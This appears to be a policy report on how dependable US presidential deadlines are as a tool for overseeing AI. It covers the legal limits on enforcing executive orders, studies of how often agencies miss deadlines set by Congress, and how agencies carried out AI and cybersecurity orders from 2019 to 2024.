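# How reliable executive deadlines are as a basis for AI oversight

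## What an executive deadline is and who can enforce it

An executive deadline is a date the president of the United States sets, in a written order or memorandum, for a federal agency to finish a piece of work. Presidents of both parties have tried to oversee artificial intelligence this way. Joe Biden gave agencies a fixed number of days to produce something in his October 2023 order on safe AI, and Donald Trump did the same in his orders of December 2025 on state AI laws and June 2026 on the most capable models. How much oversight can rest on such deadlines depends on whether agencies deliver the work, whether anyone outside government can see it and how long it lasts. It also depends on what happens when an agency misses the date, and in most cases a court will not enforce it.

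### The instruments

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute (a law passed by Congress) defines the term, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021). Presidents have nonetheless issued such instructions since George Washington asked the department heads for an account of their affairs. An order has legal effect only if the Constitution gives the president the power to issue it or Congress has delegated that power by statute.

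Under a procedure that John F. Kennedy set in 1962, a draft executive order goes first to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office in charge of the federal budget. OMB circulates it among interested agencies, and the Justice Department then checks its legality. Three drafts and three rounds of comment are common. The agencies that must meet an order's deadlines therefore usually get a chance to object to them, although presidents have skipped the procedure without legal consequence.

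A presidential memorandum can have the same legal effect as an executive order, because in the Justice Department's view a directive's effect depends on its substance rather than its label. In practice, the two differ in how public they are. The president must publish an executive order in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, unless it lacks general legal effect or applies only to federal agencies and their staff. A memorandum appears there only if the president decides that it has general legal effect. Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins* explains that this makes memoranda hard even to count. Many national security directives are classified, and the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) notes that some stay secret for decades.

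The agency's product can take several forms, including rules and guidance. A rule is a regulation that binds the public. To issue one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take written comments and explain the final version. *Reviewing Presidential Orders* (Manheim and Watts, 2019) describes how courts have added duties to disclose the technical data and to answer every significant comment. The process takes one to two years on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018), so a president who wants something in 60 or 90 days can rarely ask for a finished rule. The president can instead ask for guidance, which explains or recommends but does not itself bind the public. Guidance is quick because the agency can skip those steps, but it is weak because it usually doesn't settle anyone's rights or obligations.

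Independent agencies are a special case. These commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), write and enforce rules, but Congress placed them at some distance from the president. Five commissioners head the FTC, each for a seven-year term. Until June 2026, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

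### Inside a dated task

The basic unit of these orders is the dated task, which instructs a named agency to deliver a required product by a due date. An invented example is "Within 60 days of the date of this order, agency A, in consultation with agency B, shall develop C." This wording leaves a good deal undecided, although it looks precise.

The 60 days clearly run from the signature, but some real deadlines run from the completion of another agency's work. The December 2025 order gave the FCC's chair 90 days to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models, and Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, noted that this period would start only when the Commerce Department published its evaluation of state AI laws. If Commerce is late, the FCC's deadline moves back too, and the FCC hasn't missed it. The sentence that sets the 60-day deadline also contains no extension procedure,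 no duty to explain a delay and no default that takes effect if the deadline is missed.

In this simple version, Agency A is responsible for the result, but real orders often put several agencies in charge. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, is the June 2026 order on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). A single 60-day instruction in it puts three departments in charge and names several others to consult. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) splits that instruction into two tasks and puts the National Security Agency first for one and the Treasury first for the other. Careful readers can therefore disagree about how many tasks an order contains, even before asking whether anyone completed them.

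A directive that tells agency A to act "in consultation with agency B" doesn't give B a vote or a deadline. A could send B a draft on day 58 and call that consultation. B could also hold a draft for months, which would give A an excuse for missing its own deadline.

How firm a deadline is also depends on its verb. An agency could claim to have "developed" C with an internal draft, a pilot version or a signed final document. "Issue", "publish" and "submit to the president" are firmer, because each describes an event with a date. "Review" and "prioritize" are even less firm than "develop". The choice of verb has decided cases even in binding law. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department opened a review of its environmental procedures in 2011 and took no further action. The Congressional Research Service reports that a federal court declined to intervene despite a delay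 of more than six years, because a duty to "continue to review" procedures did not plainly oblige the department to complete a review.

Finally, the example doesn't require A to show C to anyone. Unless the president also orders publication or some other law requires disclosure, the agency can finish the work and send it to the White House without creating any public record of it.

### How a dated task can end

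A task of this kind has five possible outcomes:

1. The agency delivers on time and in public, so that outsiders can check both the date and the content.
2. The agency delivers but withholds the product, perhaps because it is classified, perhaps because nobody told the agency to publish.
3. The agency delivers late.
4. The agency never delivers.
5. The president cancels the task first, usually by revoking the whole order. Biden's 2023 AI order ended this way on January 20, 2025, and any task still open went with it.

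An outsider who finds nothing on an agency's website after the due date cannot know whether the agency is withholding the product, is running late or has given up. A government statement that the work is complete helps only to the extent that the outsider trusts it. Any count of completed tasks should therefore list publicly verified completions, where outsiders can see the product, separately from those that rest on the government's word. Some cases will still be hard to categorize, such as when an agency publishes a short summary of a classified framework, or posts a document on the due date that mostly promises a fuller one.

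### Suing over a date that Congress set

A statutory deadline is a date by which a law requires an agency to act. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions, a person harmed by a delay can sue, and a court can "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

The plaintiff has to show a concrete injury and meet the test in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), where a unanimous Supreme Court held that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. Conservation groups wanted the Bureau of Land Management to keep off-road vehicles from damaging parts of Utah that Congress might one day protect as wilderness. The bureau had a statutory duty to keep that land suitable for protection, but the Court rejected the claim because a duty to reach a goal by whatever means the agency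 chooses is not discrete enough. The groups also relied on the bureau's own land use plans, which the Court treated as statements of priorities rather than binding commitments. As an example of a duty that courts can enforce, the Court cited a 1996 telecommunications law that gave the FCC six months to establish certain regulations. A judge could have ordered the FCC to issue those regulations promptly, but could not have decided what they said.

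A missed date for a specific rule normally meets this test. What happens next depends on where the plaintiff sues, because federal appeals courts disagree, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt*, the Interior Department had missed its date for designating the habitat of an endangered minnow, and blamed a backlog from a 13-month spending moratorium that Congress had imposed. The Tenth Circuit held that the excuse was irrelevant. It reasoned, and the Ninth Circuit agrees, that judges have no discretion because Congress wrote that courts "shall" compel action unlawfully withheld.

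The D.C. Circuit, in Washington, does not always order an agency that has missed a deadline to act. In *In re Barr Laboratories*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) admitted that it had repeatedly broken a 180-day limit for processing generic drug applications, but the judges declined to step in. The agency was behind on every application, so an order would only have moved one company to the front of the queue and pushed the others back.

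To reach that result the D.C. Circuit used the TRAC factors, which take their name from a 1984 case about telephone overcharges, *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*. Most courts use them when Congress has set no date, and the D.C. Circuit uses them even when it has:

- the time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason";
- a timetable from Congress can show what is reasonable;
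- delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation;
- the court should consider what hurrying one task would do to the agency's competing priorities;
- it should also weigh the interests that the delay harms;
- it need not find any bad faith to call a delay unreasonable.

Results are hard to predict from this list. In the TRAC case, the court let a five-year delay stand, largely because the FCC assured it that work was now moving. In another case, the same court found three years too long for a rule on workers' exposure to ethylene oxide, a dangerous gas, and gave the agency 30 days to propose one. Courts often stop tolerating a delay somewhere after two or three years, a period that spans several generations of AI models.

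A plaintiff who wins such a case mostly gets another deadline. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, observe that a court can do essentially nothing more than order the agency to act within a set time. For example, when the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted on lead dust standards for eight years, the Ninth Circuit gave it 90 days to propose a rule. Agencies miss statutory deadlines more often than they meet them, so the threat of a suit is evidently often not enough to make them act on time. But a suit does give someone outside the executive branch control over the timing.

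Congress can also write the consequence of delay into the statute, using a "hammer provision". Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the agency did not issue regulations on them by the deadline. Under a 1990 food labeling law, the FDA's proposed rules would become binding if it had not issued final ones within 24 months. Another statute withheld part of the budget of certain agency offices until a final rule was issued. These consequences take effect automatically, without a lawsuit, and the Congressional Research Service found no reported decision on a suit to force an agency to act under a hammer provision. The waste law presumably also gave companies that might have preferred delay a reason to want the regulations finished, since they would otherwise face a ban.

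A president could put a mild version of this into an order, for example by suspending agencies' purchases of a product until guidance on it exists. But banning a company's practice by default would need authority from a statute.

### Why nobody can sue over a date that the president set

Executive orders typically end with a standard clause on enforcement. In Executive Order 14409, the clause provides that the order "is not intended to, and does not, create any right or benefit" that anyone could enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its officials.

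Judges apply the clause as written. Mark Moyar, a former official at the U.S. Agency for International Development, wanted the records behind decisions about a security clearance. A 1995 executive order required agencies to provide such records to people they had found ineligible. Moyar sued under the Administrative Procedure Act and also asked for mandamus, a court order requiring an official to carry out a plain duty. In *Moyar v. United States Department of Defense* (2024), three D.C. Circuit judges held that he could do neither, because the executive order disclaimed any enforceable right. Quoting an earlier ruling, they said that such an order "is not 'law'" for the purposes of the Act. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as a precedent, but it rests on published rulings from 1993, 1999 and 2023. If a person cannot enforce an order about records in their own case, it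 is hard to see how an outsider could enforce a 60-day instruction to develop a framework.

The 1995 order had told agencies to write their own regulations, and a Defense Department manual gives applicants a "right" to request the records behind an unfavorable decision. The panel sent Moyar's case back to the lower court because that right might be enforceable even though the order was not. In AI policy too, an agency that turns a president's instruction into a rule may be bound by that rule. This does not help when an agency misses the deadline for writing the rule, because there is no rule yet to enforce.

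Courts are more useful to people who want to stop an order. Manheim and Watts write that for decades, opponents waited for an agency to act on the president's instruction and then challenged the agency's action. From 2017, many began suing over the orders directly. Even these challengers struggle while an order contains only preparatory tasks. When the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, challenged Trump's 2020 order on online censorship, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that the order placed no obligation on any private party and "merely directs government officials to take preliminary steps".

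Enforcing an executive deadline therefore falls mainly to the White House. The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary who ignores an instruction, and White House staff can press for progress well before dismissal is considered. But the White House also decides whether to act on a missed deadline, and it may have lost interest or may not want to draw attention to its own stalled order. The president can also amend or revoke the order without anyone else's approval.

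Congress has some means of its own to enforce a deadline. Members can write to the agency, call its head to a hearing, supply more money or threaten to withhold it. Congress can also put the order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, so that a later president cannot simply revoke them. Most of this depends on a majority that wants to spend time on the matter. Publicity takes less effort, because a journalist or researcher needs only the order, a calendar and the agency's website to check whether a deadline was met. But it is also the means an agency can most easily defeat by withholding information.

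### What an order cannot do

Only Congress can appropriate money. Orders commonly require agencies to carry them out "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency with a new task and no new funds has to take staff and time from other work. For example, Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the department had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. Congress can also forbid spending on an order. Richards records that it repeatedly barred the use of funds between 1997 and 2009 for a legal unit that Franklin Roosevelt had ordered in 1943.

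An executive order also cannot create powers over companies that neither the Constitution nor a statute provides. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that Harry Truman acted unconstitutionally when he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production during the Korean War. Courts still use the scale that Justice Robert Jackson proposed in that case. Presidential power is greatest where Congress has authorized the action, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where the president acts against its will. A president can therefore demand a great deal of an agency but relatively little of an AI developer, unless an existing statute authorizes more. The testing framework in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and that section includes a provision that nothing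 in it authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

The limits on a president's power to command independent agencies are less settled than they were. In 2025 Trump required these agencies for the first time to follow the White House's process for reviewing regulations (*Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*, The Regulatory Review, 2026), and the AI order of that December set tasks for the chairs of the FCC and the FTC. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. The same day, it voted five to four to leave a Federal Reserve governor in office while a lawsuit over her dismissal continues (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). Dozens of other bodies have removal protections like the one the FTC lost, and the Congressional Research Service's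 *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes these as "on precarious legal footing".

Opinions differ on how much this adds to the president's control. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expects a relatively minor increase. The threat of dismissal surely makes an instruction more persuasive. But the statute, as the Supreme Court described it, gives the FTC's powers to five commissioners and not to the president alone, so replacing a commissioner is not the same as making the commission's decision. The difference may seldom matter when the chair is sympathetic. For example, the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, welcomed the December 2025 instruction in a press release the day after Trump signed it.

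## How often agencies meet deadlines set by Congress

The best long-run estimate is that federal agencies miss slightly more than half of the legally binding deadlines that Congress sets for their rules. Narrower counts range from 38% to nearly 80% missed, largely because they cover different agencies, laws and kinds of work.

### The main counts

The widest count is by Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, a study for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. It covers proposed and final rules across the federal government from 1995 to 2014. Of 2,684 deadlines with enough information to judge, agencies met 47.4% and missed just over 1,400. (The study's conclusion gives "nearly 1,300" missed deadlines, but that is roughly the number that agencies met, so it is probably a slip.)

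Compliance varied widely by year and by agency. Agencies met more than 70% of the deadlines that fell in 2000 and under 35% of those that fell in 2011, although the two years had similar numbers of deadlines (188 and 180). Over the whole period, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) met 64.5% of its deadlines and the Interior Department met 63%, while five other departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, each met about 40%. The Commerce Department, which the December 2025 AI order directed to evaluate state laws, met between 52% and 66% in each presidential term from 1996 to 2012.

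The consumer group Public Citizen found a much worse record in *Obama Administration Fails to Issue Rules on Time* (2012). It looked at 159 rules from 12 agencies that protect health, safety and consumers. The agencies had missed the deadline for 78% of them, and more than half were still unfinished.

Several counts concern one law, the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which overhauled American health insurance. The think tank American Action Forum's *Analysis Finds Obamacare Already Missed Nearly Half of Its Regulatory Deadlines* (2012) found that agencies had missed 20 of 42 deadlines for issuing rules, or 47%. A year later, Reason's *Administration Has Missed Half of Legally Mandated Obamacare Deadlines* described an unpublished Congressional Research Service memo that listed 82 deadlines, of which the administration had missed 41. According to the John Locke Foundation, nine of the 82 had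 become moot, eight of them because Congress never provided the money. Without those nine, the share missed rises to 56%.

*Administration fails to meet deadlines in its own health law* (2011), from the office of Senator Tom Coburn, a critic of the law, gives the lowest figure, 38 missed deadlines out of 101 at the Department of Health and Human Services. The list included deadlines for reports to Congress as well as for rules.

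The EPA appears to have met deadlines less often under the Clean Air Act than it does on average. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025) cites a 2005 Government Accountability Office audit, which found that the agency had missed the deadline for 256 of 338 required actions. However, the agency had completed most of the required actions by the time of the audit.

| Count | Work covered | Period | Deadlines missed |
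|---|---|---|---|
| Atherley | Proposed and final rules, government-wide | 1995–2014 | About 1,410 of 2,684 (53%) |
| Public Citizen | Rules at 12 health, safety and consumer agencies | Rules listed in fall 2011 | 78% of 159 |
| American Action Forum | Affordable Care Act rules | To June 2012 | 20 of 42 (47%) |
| Congressional Research Service memo, via Reason | Affordable Care Act deadlines in the law's first three years | To May 2013 | 41 of 82 (50%) |
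| Senator Coburn's office | Health department tasks under the same law, including reports | To November 2011 | 38 of 101 (38%) |
| Government Accountability Office, via Wu | EPA actions under the Clean Air Act | To 2005 | 256 of 338 (76%) |

All of these measures record only whether a deadline was met, so a rule issued a week late counts the same as one never issued. Wu reports that Gersen and O'Connell's 2008 study found an average gap of 386 days between deadline and completion, and 508 days for the most significant rules. Some tasks take far longer. In 2008 Congress called for a program to keep ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer ingredient, away from bomb makers, and Sylvester (2024) noted that it was still incomplete.

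### What the Unified Agenda can and cannot show

Atherley and Public Citizen both took their data from the Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned and recently completed rules, which OMB normally publishes in spring and fall. Each entry gives an identification number, whether a legal deadline applies, the due date and the dates of the steps taken so far. To calculate a compliance rate, a researcher takes the latest entry for each rule and checks whether the agency took the required step by the due date. Atherley wrote a program to collect these details for thousands of entries.

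Agencies report the due dates in the Agenda themselves, and many entries are incomplete. Atherley found more than 4,320 statutory deadlines but could use only 2,684. Some of the rest were for steps outside the main rulemaking stages, and many lacked a date or a clearly required action. If agencies fill in the entries for late rules less carefully, the true compliance rate is lower than 47%, but the Agenda offers no way to check whether they do.

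Atherley's judgment calls tended to favor the agencies. If an entry gave only a month, Atherley assumed that the agency had acted on the 1st and that the deadline fell on the 15th. Atherley also counted temporary rules, which an agency can issue before taking comments, as finished.

Public Citizen's method probably overstated how often agencies miss deadlines. Public Citizen sampled rules from a single edition of the Agenda, fall 2011. A rule finished on time soon drops off the list, while an overdue rule keeps reappearing, so any single edition contains too many late rules. This may explain much of the gap between Public Citizen's 78% and Atherley's 53%, although 2011 was also an unusually bad year.

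### Why agencies miss the dates

Some explanations for missed deadlines concern capacity. Agencies have limited staff, and Gersen and O'Connell point out that a deadline moves people from work without a deadline to work with one. When Congress sets many deadlines at once, agencies have less work without deadlines to take people from. In *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, Bertelli and Doherty (2019) studied all the rules with statutory deadlines that appeared in the Agenda between 1995 and 2012. They treat lateness as a management problem, in which officials choose what to work on within the limits of agency capacity and political feasibility.

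Other people can also delay an agency's rules. The Affordable Care Act required plain-English summaries of insurance plans, and the final rule came out almost a year late. California Healthline's *HHS Has Missed Nearly Half of Reform Law's Deadlines, Study Finds* traced the problem to a group of state-level advisers, whose delays held up even the first proposal. Agencies must also wait for the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of OMB, to review important rules before they can publish them.

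Other explanations concern what the agency wants. Potter (2017), in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, argues that agencies use timing to escape oversight by Congress, the president and the courts. They hurry to lock in a rule when the political climate suits them, and otherwise "slow-roll" it in the hope that the climate improves. Potter modelled how long more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus took, and the results fitted this argument. Most of those rules presumably had no statutory deadline, since Gersen and O'Connell found that only about 8% of rulemakings had one. The study is therefore better evidence that agencies delay on purpose than that they miss legal deadlines on purpose.

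*A Race for the Regs*, which uses Agenda data from 1997 to 2014, finds that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and that statutory deadlines speed them up further in those periods. This suggests that capacity alone doesn't explain how quickly agencies finish rules.

Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, tried to separate these explanations. They took 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that gave the Interior Department power to make rules and matched them with the rules the department then issued. They measured whether a statute ever led to a final rule, on time or not. Of the 72 statutes that ordered the department to regulate, 45 (63%) produced at least one rule, compared with 36% of the 318 that only allowed it to.

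The department seemed to have the resources to write rules, because it kept issuing optional ones while some mandatory ones waited for 20 years or more. Yackee and Yackee also found little support for the theory that courts and White House reviewers have made rulemaking too laborious. About 69% of the mandatory statutes led to at least a proposal, so most of the failures happened before the laborious part began. They provisionally conclude that the most likely cause was disagreement between the agency and Congress. They also raise the possibility that a later Congress no longer wanted the rule.

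The paper's case against the resource explanation is weaker than it looks. The Interior Department was a collection of 17 rule-writing agencies, and a wildlife biologist with spare time cannot easily write a rule on mining. An optional rule can also be more urgent than a mandatory one. And in the paper's own statistical model, a statute was less likely to produce a rule in years when the department issued more other proposals, as one would expect if staff were short.

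### Are the dates simply impossible?

Agencies often complain that Congress sets impossible deadlines. A news item on the R Street Institute's website, *Study: Agencies miss rulemaking deadlines half the time*, presented unrealistic dates and the lack of consequences as the two main causes of missed deadlines in Atherley's findings. Atherley wrote, more cautiously, that the reasons are "not entirely clear".

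Some deadlines were impossible to meet. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos 2023) gives the example of Yucca Mountain, the planned nuclear waste site in Nevada. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process the Energy Department's license application, then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012 the department had about $25 million left for a process that cost it $14 million a month.

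Other deadlines were merely very ambitious. According to Wu, the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation, required more than 400 rules within a year. Atherley also found that surprisingly many statutory deadlines require action within two years, which is tight given how long rulemaking takes. Weissman (2016), the president of Public Citizen, told a congressional committee that major rules take a full presidential term. Dodd-Frank and the Affordable Care Act account for most of the 2011 deadlines, and that year's low compliance rate is the best evidence that overambitious deadlines reduce compliance.

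But impossible deadlines don't explain the differences between agencies very well. The EPA and the Transportation Department faced almost the same number of deadlines in the period Atherley studied, 312 and 307, but the EPA met about 65% of them and Transportation about 40%. Congress may have set harsher deadlines for Transportation, but nobody seems to have shown that it did. Impossible deadlines also don't easily explain very long delays. If Congress allows one year for a rule that needs three, the rule should arrive two years late, not ten or fifteen. And of the 390 statutes in the Interior Department's record, only 27 contained a deadline, yet more than a third of the mandatory statutes produced no rule.

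Impossible deadlines are probably a main reason agencies miss the deadlines in a few very large laws. Over the whole period, they seem to be one cause among several, and no study has measured how much they contribute.

### What raises compliance

Deadlines have some effect even when agencies miss them. Gersen and O'Connell found that a statutory deadline speeds up a rule by around 100 days on average. In one of Yackee and Yackee's models, a deadline raises the chance that a rule will appear at all from 39% to 60%, but the estimate rests on few cases and barely passes a lenient test of statistical significance. Atherley found higher compliance in presidents' second terms, but had only three presidents to compare.

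The largest difference is between deadlines set by Congress and those set by courts. Agencies met nearly 80% of the almost 600 court-ordered deadlines in Atherley's data. One example is a rule on hexavalent chromium, a toxic compound used in dyes and anti-corrosion coatings. In 1993 a labor union and Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to limit workers' exposure to it. Little happened for nearly a decade, and a first lawsuit failed. In 2002 a court ordered the agency to proceed, and the two sides settled on a proposal in October 2004 and a final rule in February 2006, both of which the agency issued on time.

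Part of that gap reflects which agencies face court deadlines. More than 500 of those deadlines applied to the EPA and the Interior Department, the two agencies that best meet deadlines set by Congress. Within the EPA alone, compliance rises from about 65% for deadlines set by Congress to nearly 90% for court deadlines, which is a large difference but smaller than the government-wide gap.

It is unclear how much of agencies' compliance with court-supervised deadlines comes from fear of a judge's displeasure. In the chromium case, the agency agreed to the timetable in a settlement, so it presumably thought it could meet the dates. Congress can set a date without the agency's agreement. To get the same benefit, a president could let agencies propose their own dates and then hold them to those, although the agency in the chromium case was also under court supervision.

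Wu proposes rewarding agencies that meet deadlines instead of penalizing late ones more heavily. Congress would promise lighter judicial review, or none, for rules issued on time, and late rules would get the usual review. At present, an agency with too little time and staff can neglect other duties, miss the deadline, or meet it with a hasty rule that a court may strike down. Courts ask whether the agency examined the relevant evidence and explained its decision satisfactorily, which is harder to do in a hurry.

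The reward of lighter court review would be largely new. Gersen and O'Connell wrote that some courts already go easier on the substance of rules made under a deadline, but Wu searched federal appeals decisions and found hints of this in only two of 103. Wu's argument is theoretical, and no agency has worked under such a scheme. Wu accepts that lighter review could lead to worse decisions, and that the scheme may never suit an agency that opposes the law. Such an agency can even welcome a shortage of resources. The Fish and Wildlife Service once asked Congress to cap its funding for endangered species work so that it could defend itself against lawsuits over missed deadlines.

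A president could not adopt Wu's idea by executive order, because limiting what courts may review requires a statute. The idea would also have little effect on a report or a testing framework, which courts seldom review.

### Dates that agencies set for themselves

If agencies missed deadlines mainly because Congress knows too little about their work, they should do better with dates they set themselves. This can be tested with the Unified Agenda, where agencies also list when they expect to publish each rule. In *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda*, Groseclose (1994) compared the EPA's forecasts for its Clean Air Act rules with what happened, using the seven editions from October 1989 to October 1992.

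The EPA missed 86% of its own dates for proposing rules, by almost five months on average. Final rules, which should be easier to predict, still came nearly four months late. Congress had set deadlines for 44% of the rules, and those rules were late about as often as the rest. The period was difficult because Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in November 1990, which gave the agency much new work. Still, the EPA could revise its forecasts every six months, and it revised more than 80% of them, typically pushing the date back by about half a year.

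The target dates that agencies give in the Agenda are not binding. The EPA called them "honest estimates" and said it was not committing to act by them. Atherley cites research by Lavertu and Webb Yackee suggesting that agencies choose more optimistic target dates when a rule has a deadline set by Congress. Agencies still miss their target dates. According to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*, agencies in the second Trump administration soon began missing the dates in its first Agenda, which was itself published late.

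Agencies sometimes write deadlines for themselves into binding regulations. Mastrodimos suggests that they do this to constrain later officials or to make a promise believable. They occasionally miss these deadlines too, and courts disagree about whether to enforce them.

### How far the rates carry over to executive orders

Tasks in an executive order should be easier in one respect than the ones in these counts, because most call for reports, plans or guidance, which need no public comment process. The health law counts offer weak evidence of this difference. Agencies missed 38% of the deadlines on Senator Coburn's list, which mixed reports with rules, and roughly half of those in the other two counts. But the three counts have different end dates and cover different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

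Agencies should also be more willing to meet a president's deadlines than those set by Congress, because the president has usually appointed the people who must meet them, though it is doubtful how much this helps. Barack Obama's appointees missed about half of the deadlines in the Affordable Care Act, his own signature law. American Action Forum noted that he could not blame independent agencies for this, as he could with Dodd-Frank. Work had at least begun on 19 of the 20 late items in the group's count, and California Healthline reported that the department had generally met the dates for the biggest policies. Political will may therefore help agencies meet deadlines for the few tasks a president cares about most, but help less with the rest of a long list.

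An executive deadline, however, lacks the outside enforcement that seems to increase compliance with court orders. For example, Executive Order 12866 gives OIRA, a White House office, 90 days to review a rule, with one possible 30-day extension, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. In 2012, Public Citizen found that all 14 rules in its sample that were under OIRA review had been waiting longer than 120 days. The sample leaned toward slow rules, so it does not measure how often OIRA overran, but it does show that the White House has let an executive deadline slip even when its own staff had to meet it.

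Agencies probably meet fewer than half of the deadlines for the few tasks in an executive order that require a rule, since presidents tend to allow months where Congress allows a year or more. The rate should be higher for reports and guidance, but these counts can't show how much higher. The Unified Agenda lists rules, so most of what a president orders never appears in it, and researchers have to look for each document separately to calculate a completion rate.

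## What agencies delivered under the AI and cybersecurity orders of 2019 to 2024

Researchers have checked several presidential orders on AI and cybersecurity task by task, looking for the documents each task required. They could confirm completion of fewer than 40% of the requirements in the first AI mandates, from 2019 and 2020, and 71% of the tasks due in the first 180 days of Joe Biden's October 2023 order. Agencies clearly improved, but it is unclear by how much because the two percentages have different bases. Outsiders could confirm much less about the reporting that the 2023 order required from frontier developers.

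### The first AI mandates

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, in 2019 and Executive Order 13960, on the government's own use of AI, in December 2020. Congress also passed the AI in Government Act in 2020. Among other things, agencies had to produce plans identifying their regulatory authority over AI and inventories of how they were using it.

Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho wrote the main account of what followed, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). They looked for public evidence that agencies had carried out each requirement in the three mandates. They also searched more than 200 federal agencies for the plans and inventories.

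Lawrence, Cui and Ho could verify the implementation of less than 40% of all the requirements. Of the agencies they examined for a plan, 88% had not provided one, and roughly half or more had not filed an inventory. The president or Congress had meant many of these documents to be public, so an agency that wrote one but did not publish it had still not fully complied. The researchers blamed a "leadership vacuum" and a lack of capacity, both in the agencies and nationally.

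The 40% figure combines a statute with two executive orders, so it cannot show whether agencies took Congress more seriously than the president. It also combines tasks with and without deadlines. According to Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), researchers could verify a considerably higher share of the tasks with deadlines in these earlier orders. The deadlines may not be the reason, since presidents tend to set them for tasks with a definite product, which are also the easiest to check.

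### Two cybersecurity orders

Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021, partly in response to the SolarWinds attack. Hackers had hidden code in updates to network software that federal agencies used widely, and nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked progress almost three years later. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024), agencies had completed 49 of 55 requirements (89%) and partly completed five, while one did not apply. The unfinished work included a fuller definition of critical software and improvements to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the order had created.

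The 89% completion rate is high, but GAO measured it on a favorable set of requirements. GAO started with the order's 115 provisions, set aside those without a government-wide leadership or oversight role, and merged some that depended on each other, which left 55. Marisol Cruz Cain of GAO told Federal News Network that these were the ones the auditors thought most foundational. They fell mainly to three agencies with long experience of writing guidance for others, so the rate is weak evidence of whether the rest of the government then secured its own systems. GAO also recorded only whether agencies had finished, so a task completed two years late would count as complete.

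The other order, Executive Order 13984, had a much worse start. Trump signed it on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. It concerned foreign hackers who rent computing power from American cloud companies. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), it directed the department to propose "know your customer" rules, which would require cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order gave Commerce 180 days, which ran out in July 2021.

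Commerce published the proposed rule on January 29, 2024, about two and a half years late. The order had asked only for a proposal, which is not binding. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the rule would have imposed significant identification, monitoring and reporting duties on cloud companies and their foreign resellers. In its comments that April, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly and ineffective, and asked the government to revise or rescind the order itself. The policy database AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025, more than four years after Trump signed the order.

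In November 2026, BIS (2026) used its export control powers to issue a rule on a related problem, remote access to advanced American chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for such chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. It took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. The rule restricts who may receive the computing power, whereas the 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to identify their customers.

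The 2024 proposal also shows how much a completion record depends on which order's deadline is used. Biden's 2023 AI order repeated and extended the request for cloud rules, with new deadlines. The proposal was two and a half years late under the 2021 order, but under the 2023 order it was one day late for one deadline, which fell on a Sunday, and three months early for another. Stanford HAI marked both new tasks as implemented.

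### The tasks in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Stanford HAI published a tracker for the order within weeks and counted 150 requirements, of which 108 (72%) had a deadline. GAO described the order as having "over 100" requirements; the count depends on how one divides up the text.

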